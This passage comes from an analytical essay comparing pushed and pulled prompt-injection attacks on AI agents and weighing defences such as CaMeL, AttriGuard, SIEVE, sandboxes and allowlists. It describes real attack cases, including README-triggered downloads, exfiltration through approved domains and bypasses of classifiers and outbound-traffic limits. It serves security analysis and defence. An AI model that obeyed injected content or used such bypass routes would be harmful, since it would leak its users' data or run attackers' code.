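which grows with the number of victims after all. Push attackers face the same cost. So "no additional effort" is at best true up to the point where the agent runs the attacker's code. Some later steps, such as mining cryptocurrency, are easy to automate, while others, such as negotiating a ransom, may not be.

Herley argues that if an attack took almost no effort, attackers would exploit every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared. Yet outsiders had registered only about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's data. Criminals may not have noticed the opportunity yet, and registries block some of the names. Most invented names may also bring in too few installations to be worth the effort.

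### From delivering messages to placing content

A more realistic version of the pull attacker's cost separates the initial work from the work for each planted resource:

*G* = *G*₀ + *gM*

Here *M* is the number of resources, and *g* is the effort of choosing, creating and maintaining each one. The total effort then grows with the number of places where the attacker puts content, rather than with the number of people who receive it.

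For skills, *g* can be very low. Yuan and colleagues note that ClawHub accepts publishers whose accounts are a week old, and that another registry, SkillsMP, automatically lists skills from public GitHub repositories. Finding places that many agents will visit is harder. Of the 1,616 different addresses that models gave in Spira and colleagues' tests, only 18 were both available to register and suggested by more than one model. Unclaimed names in companies' llms.txt files were also rare.

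Language models may make this kind of search cheaper. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes a simple model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the weakness. If that cost drops sharply, attackers can profit from thousands of niche programs that were not worth attacking before. Similarly, a pull attacker might plant content for obscure projects that get only a few hundred requests each.

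But the same models can write tailored emails. If they cut the cost of a tailored message from $10 to 10 cents, a pull attacker would need about 22,300 requests instead of 220 to come out cheaper. Cheap automation could therefore remove much of pull's advantage over targeted push attacks, even while making both more common.

Pulling clearly lowers the effort for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are, has found a popular name that agents often get wrong, and wants to reach coding agents that nobody can email. Reaching each additional victim then takes almost no extra effort until somebody removes the content or an update makes the agent check the address. For assistants that read email, pulling is much less certain to save anything over a bulk email campaign, and at the prices above it may save nothing. The attacker no longer needs a list of email addresses, but has to keep finding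 places where agents will look. Against one chosen person or company, pulling will often take more work than sending an email.

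## Which defences work against pushed content, and which against pulled content?

An attack succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the action does damage. Defenders can try to stop the attack at any of these steps. Defences at the first step depend heavily on whether the content was pushed or pulled, while later ones mostly work the same way for both.

| Step | Push | Pull |
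|---|---|---|
| **Arrival** | Sender checks, mail filters, limits on who can write to a mailbox or calendar | Search before fetching, approved or pinned sources, registry rules on names, reserved names, scans of published files |
| **Compliance** | Training to rank instructions by source; detectors at the mail server or in the application | The same training; detectors in the application, run on everything the tools return |
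| **Harmful action** | Fixed plans, fewer privileges, sandboxes, limits on outgoing traffic, user approval | The same, though a fixed plan is little use if the agent has to follow downloaded instructions |

### Checks on incoming messages

Mail servers can check which domain a message came from. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and signs outgoing messages cryptographically, and the receiving server checks both. This makes it hard to forge an email from someone's bank. But an attacker can register a new domain and send correctly signed mail from it, because the signature proves only which domain sent the message.

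A company can go further and let its assistant read only mail from known senders. That would stop most strangers, but sales and support teams need to hear from people they don't know. The restriction also doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

None of these checks runs when an agent fetches a file. The file arrives over an encrypted connection that the agent opened, often to a site such as GitHub that the company's firewall allows. There is no sender to check. GitHub's security certificate shows that the agent has reached the real GitHub, but not that the repository belongs to the developer the user had in mind. A web filter that blocks known malicious domains doesn't help either, unless the company blocks GitHub entirely.

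The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies in the US, Canada and New Zealand, warns about both pushed content (phishing emails to agents that monitor a mailbox) and pulled content (malicious text that web searches bring into the context).

### Search before fetching

The easiest defence against invented addresses is to make the agent look a project up before downloading it. Cursor CLI rarely produced a wrong address when it searched, but almost always did when it didn't. Spira and colleagues suggest showing the model worked examples in which a search comes first, or changing the download tool so that it won't run until the agent has searched. Changing the tool is better because it can enforce the search every time, while examples only make a search more likely.

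Requiring a search adds a step and a short delay, and it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses the right result. If several projects have similar names, the user's request may not identify the right one, so the agent should probably show the candidates and ask.

Search results can also be poisoned, as Island found when Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious repository for Walmart. In ClawHub's marketplace, a malicious skill can outrank the real one because the ranking is based partly on free-text descriptions written by the skills' publishers. Requiring OpenClaw to search ClawHub first could therefore lead it to the attacker's skill.

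The ordinary chat version of Claude already has a stricter rule, under which its page-fetching tool may open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Willison explains that Anthropic designed this to stop an attacker from making Claude put private data into a web address. Ayush Paul's attack got around the rule because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Anthropic has since removed that exception.

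The same rule would stop an agent from opening an address the model invented, since neither the user nor the search tool supplied it. But it would also stop the agent from following links between documentation pages, which coding agents often need to do.

### Approved and pinned sources

A company can keep a list of repositories and packages that its agents may use. It can also pin each package by recording the exact version and usually a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. If someone later changes the files, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation fails.

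An allowlist of reviewed sources is probably the strongest defence against pulled content at the arrival step, but somebody has to review each source and keep the list up to date. It helps least with new projects, which aren't on anybody's list yet and whose owners models most often misidentify. A developer who wants to try a newly popular tool will either wait for a review or bypass the list. If a malicious package is pinned by mistake, everyone who uses the list will get it.

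The list also has to be specific. Approving all of GitHub approves every repository that anyone puts there.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a looser version of this idea. Its default rules, which Willison examined in March 2026, let the agent install packages that the project's own files already list. The exception doesn't cover packages whose names the agent chose itself, because of the risk of squatting. The rules also treat code as external if it comes from a repository the agent downloaded during the session, even though the files are on the user's machine. This is sensible, given Spira and colleagues' finding that agents trust whatever they have downloaded.

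The rules still leave gaps. Willison pointed out that a listed package might not be pinned to a specific version, so the agent can install a newly compromised one, as had happened with the LiteLLM package that same day. A classifier model applies the rules, so it can also mistakenly allow something that ordinary code would have blocked.

### What registries can do about names

Spira and colleagues propose that platforms make project names unique. GitHub could stop an account from creating a repository with the same name as someone else's, so an agent that guessed the wrong owner would usually get an error instead of an attacker's copy.

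Requiring projects to have unique names would be very disruptive. Programmers routinely copy other people's projects to work on them, and these copies normally keep the original name. Many unrelated projects also share ordinary names. An attacker who heard about a forthcoming project could also claim its name first.

Requiring unique names wouldn't stop models from inventing them. Package names on PyPI are already unique, but models still suggest names that nobody has registered. Registries can block names that are very close to existing ones, and ClawHub says it is considering stronger checks of this kind. But the typical invented skill name in Yuan and colleagues' study was six character changes away from any real one, so most would pass such a check.

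Defensive registration is more practical. The platform works out which wrong names models are likely to produce, registers them and redirects requests to the real project. In Spira and colleagues' tests, a single reserved name would have covered nearly all the failed installations of ClawHub's second most downloaded skill. For half of the new GitHub projects they tested, reserving the most common wrong address would have removed much of the risk.

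The rest is harder to remove, because models also make many less common guesses. New projects appear every day, and a new model may guess differently. Someone also has to decide who controls the reserved names and pay for the work. Platforms have one advantage over attackers, because every request for a missing address fails on the platform's own servers. GitHub could in principle use those failures to find the names worth reserving, without querying any models.

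Registries can also scan what people publish, which catches known malware and crude injections before any agent downloads them. Removing an item once protects every later visitor. But Spira and colleagues cite research from June 2026 in which simple techniques got past the scanners for skills. Their realistic README contained no text aimed at an AI, so a search for injected instructions would have found nothing.

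A stricter scanner would flag more legitimate files. Instructions to run setup scripts are common in ordinary projects, and most of the suspicious phrases in Google's scan of the web came from articles about prompt injection. A file can also be harmless when the registry scans it but lead to something malicious later, as with llms.txt files that point to unclaimed names.

### Training models and detecting injections

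A model trained on the instruction hierarchy may still ignore malicious text that reaches it. David C also mentions marking outside text as data, which Microsoft found made injection harder.

These methods can make an agent less useful. Ying and colleagues compared several on AgentDojo. The attack results here are for injected text posing as an important message, the most successful of the seven attacks against an undefended agent:

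| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 45.1% |
| Warn the model about injections | 82.5% | 46.8% |
| Repeat the user's request | 90.0% | 17.6% |
| Mark outside text as data | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Small detector model (DeBERTa) | 40.0% | 3.6% |

The detector stopped most attacks, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the detector, because any detection ended the task. Marking outside text worked even better against attacks, but still reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. All seven attacks were static, so these results are close to the best case for the defences.

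*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker who knew the defence and the user's task, saw the agent's responses and could try many times. Attacks succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against existing defences that had done well in static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* found the same pattern in 2025.

He and his colleagues think such a well-informed attacker is unlikely in practice. An attacker who publishes a page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, and never sees the agent's responses. But they can install the same agent and practise on common requests, so they can still adapt attacks that they deliver through pulled content.

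Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that filters on the user's input can't inspect documents that the application retrieves afterwards. They combined an input filter with restrictions on retrieved text and a check on the model's output, which reduced attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single layer reduced it to 38.6%. The models tested were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

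The system also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. A chatbot user might not mind that, but at the same rate, an agent that reads 20 documents per task would average about one false alarm each time, and a coding agent can easily read more files than that.

For pushed email, a company can run a detector at the mail server and protect every assistant behind it. For pulled content, the detector has to be in the agent's own application or on the model provider's servers, because nothing else checks each result before the model reads it. For example, Anthropic uses a probe in Claude Code that checks files, web pages and other tool results, and adds a warning to the context if something looks like an injection.

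Recent models resist prompt injection much better than those in most academic tests. In a challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. But the assistant had explicit rules against following such emails, and all the attacks were pushes aimed at one secret, so the result doesn't show how well an agent that installs software would resist.

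Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test in which 720 injection attempts failed. The testing company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With Codex's automatic review switched on, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.83%.

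Anthropic paid for this test. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models tested, so the results measure resistance to attacks that transfer between models. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, finding no failures would still be compatible with about 4% of scenarios being vulnerable to such attacks.

### Judging the action instead of the text

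Since an attacker can reword an injection endlessly, some defences ignore the wording and examine the resulting tool call. AttriGuard, a method from He and colleagues, tests whether the agent would still make the call if the outside text weren't prompting it to. Before each call, the system reruns the agent's step with a version of the outside content that keeps the facts but weakens any commands. If the rerun doesn't produce the call, or produces a substantially different one, the system blocks the original call.

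AttriGuard stopped every static attack, but it reduced usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens used. With Gemini 2.5, adaptive attacks against it succeeded 6.6% of the time, far less often than against the other defences in the same test.

He and colleagues say AttriGuard does not handle cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever an outside file says, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. This exclusion matters a great deal for pulled content, because a developer who asks an agent to install a project by following its README has given almost exactly that instruction. If the README is malicious, the agent is still doing what the user asked when it runs the README's script.

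*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty. A user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains the correct account number and an injected demand for a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document. A defence that checks only whether the agent may make payments, or only which document the account number came from, can't distinguish them.

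The SIEVE system draws up the expected sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything, and records where each value should come from. If a call matches this plan exactly, ordinary code approves it. If it doesn't, or the code can't tell, another model decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time on AgentDojo, and 5.94% on a benchmark where the agent has to work out the right action from outside content. The higher figure is more relevant to coding agents, which act on outside content all the time.

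### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further and prevents outside text from changing the plan at all. Consider again the user who wants an assistant to find an email with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to their partner:

1. One model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a short program: search the mailbox, extract the flight number from the itinerary, look up the partner's address and send the number there.
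2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and searches the mailbox. The search returns an email in which an attacker has hidden an order to send the company's sales figures to an outside address.
3. A second model reads the email and extracts a flight number. This model can't call any tools, so it has no means of sending the sales figures even if it is fooled.
4. The interpreter labels the flight number as coming from that email, and keeps the label on anything computed from it.
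5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. The recipient came from the user's address book, and the rules allow the user's partner to receive this information, so the message goes out.

Only one instruction in the program sends anything, and the model that wrote the program never read the attacker's email. This separates control flow (which actions happen and in what order) from the untrusted data. It works much like a parameterised query, except that a language model writes the query.

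CaMeL doesn't ensure that the data is true. The attacker's email could contain a false flight number, and the assistant would send it to the partner. Agent data injection, which forges facts rather than giving orders, can therefore still do some harm, although CaMeL's labels and rules limit where a forged value can go.

In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every attack, but usefulness fell by about 20% and the agent used about five times as many tokens. Many tasks also can't be planned in advance. For example, if the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in today's mail, the first model can't predict which tools the program will need.

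CaMeL is a particularly poor fit for pulled software. Suppose the user asks the system to install and run a new GitHub project, giving only its name. The first model has to write the project's address into the program, and if it invents the owner, the mistake is in the trusted part of the system. The labels would show that the address came from the plan, with no attacker involved. The model also can't plan the installation without reading the README. So CaMeL would have to either leave the installation to the user or let downloaded instructions determine what runs, which it was designed to prevent.

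### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simpler design rules assume that an injection will eventually succeed. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to an attacker. An agent with all three can leak the user's data, so he advises removing at least one. He thinks outgoing communication is usually the easiest to restrict, because an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful.

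Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is broader. It says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

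The difference matters because the trifecta only concerns data theft. It doesn't cover an agent that reads a malicious page and deletes the user's files, whereas the Rule of Two counts deletion as a change. But the Rule of Two still allows an agent with no private data to download and run a malicious program, because doing so requires only two of the properties. An attacker could then use the machine in a botnet.

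David C recommends a related rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that when a model processes something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do. An agent that has searched the web could have read content from anyone on the internet, so it would have to finish the session with almost no privileges. Few people would put up with a coding agent that limited, though splitting the work between one agent that reads and another that acts could help.

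These rules apply equally to pushed and pulled content because they limit what the agent can do, regardless of how the malicious text got in. They also cover pull attacks that contain no instructions. For example, an agent that can't reach the company's secrets can't expose them to a malicious package.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. After his attack on Claude Code, Johann Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping login keys and home folders out of their reach. Willison agrees, and trusts a sandbox more than any check by a model because ordinary software enforces the sandbox's limits.

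The boundary has to cover everything the agent can influence. In March 2026, Willison described an attack by Adnan Khan on the Cline coding assistant's project. Cline had an agent that read every new issue, and a malicious issue title could make it install a package. The agent had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of downloaded files with the process that had those keys, so malicious files could pass from the agent to that process. An anonymous attacker later published a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

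Lists of permitted commands can fail too. Snowflake's Cortex agent could run a file-display command without asking for approval, because the command seemed harmless. A malicious README used a terminal feature to hide a download inside that command, and the agent ran the attacker's code. Willison prefers to assume that an agent can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process.

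Limits on outgoing traffic have had similar holes:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent, could contact only approved domains. One was Anthropic's own service, and researchers showed that an injected agent could upload the user's files there to an attacker's account.
- The email program Superhuman loaded images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An injected email made the assistant send private messages to an attacker's form.
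- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Such an email could contain outside images that leaked data when the user opened it.

In the first two cases, the approved domain also accepted data from anyone with an account. This is a serious problem for coding agents because the sites they most need, such as GitHub and the package registries, let the public upload content.

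Limiting an agent's network traffic is one of the few defences that can stop a pull attack at two steps. An agent without a network connection can't fetch the attacker's page, and it can't send anything out afterwards. Only the second effect helps against pushed content such as a malicious email, because the agent doesn't have to fetch it. A complete block also stops the agent from fetching anything useful, so most products restrict connections instead.

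OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry private data. OpenAI says the mode doesn't prevent injections from appearing, for example in a stored copy of a web page or an uploaded file, and that they could still make an answer wrong. Willison likes the design because it doesn't depend on another model's judgement, but he says its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection.

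### Asking the user

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. This is meant to catch anything harmful that the other defences miss, but people quickly stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

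The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and people may take more care with their own machines. But even much more careful people would miss many dangerous commands. In a separate test with deliberately difficult attacks, the AI safety company Apollo Research found that the classifier missed 12%, which fell to 7% after improvements.

User approval is probably weakest against pulled content. Users ask for a project by name because they don't remember who owns it, so they have little basis for judging a plausible address when asked to approve it. An unexpected request to send company files to a stranger would be easier to spot. A better approval prompt would show the repository's owner, age and popularity next to any similarly named projects, although FakeGit copied several of these signs.

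### Whether a model could ever be enough

Security agencies doubt that better models will solve prompt injection. David C writes that it may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". He advises developers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. He wants ordinary code to enforce limits on what the system can do.

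The NCSC's later statements take the same position. The joint guidance from May 2026 says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

Anthropic's staff have been much more optimistic. Cat Wu told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that Anthropic should have called its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". But the article itself says that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk", and it recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

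OpenAI's published position is closer to the NCSC's. Its head of security called prompt injection unsolved in 2025, and it designed Lockdown Mode on the assumption that some injections will get through. OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers and reports large improvements. Google doesn't rely on the model alone either. It runs each task of its new personal agent, Gemini Spark, in a fresh isolated machine and sends the agent's traffic through a gateway that checks for data leaks.

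The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Anthropic compares auto mode with a tired person clicking "approve", and on its evidence auto mode is clearly better. The NCSC compares models with parameterised queries, which block SQL injection however the attacker words the input. No test result so far meets that standard, and more tests of the same kind can't meet it, because an attacker can always look for an input the testers didn't try.

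Ye and colleagues expect new attacks to keep appearing as old ones are blocked, without end, unless models learn to recognise reliably who wrote each piece of text. If a new architecture could do that, the NCSC's main argument would be much weaker, because it rests on current models having no real boundary between instructions and data.

Even such a model would need most of the defences against pulled content, because it could still install the wrong software. The NCSC's advice to limit access is therefore sound for agents that install software, whichever side turns out to be right about the model.
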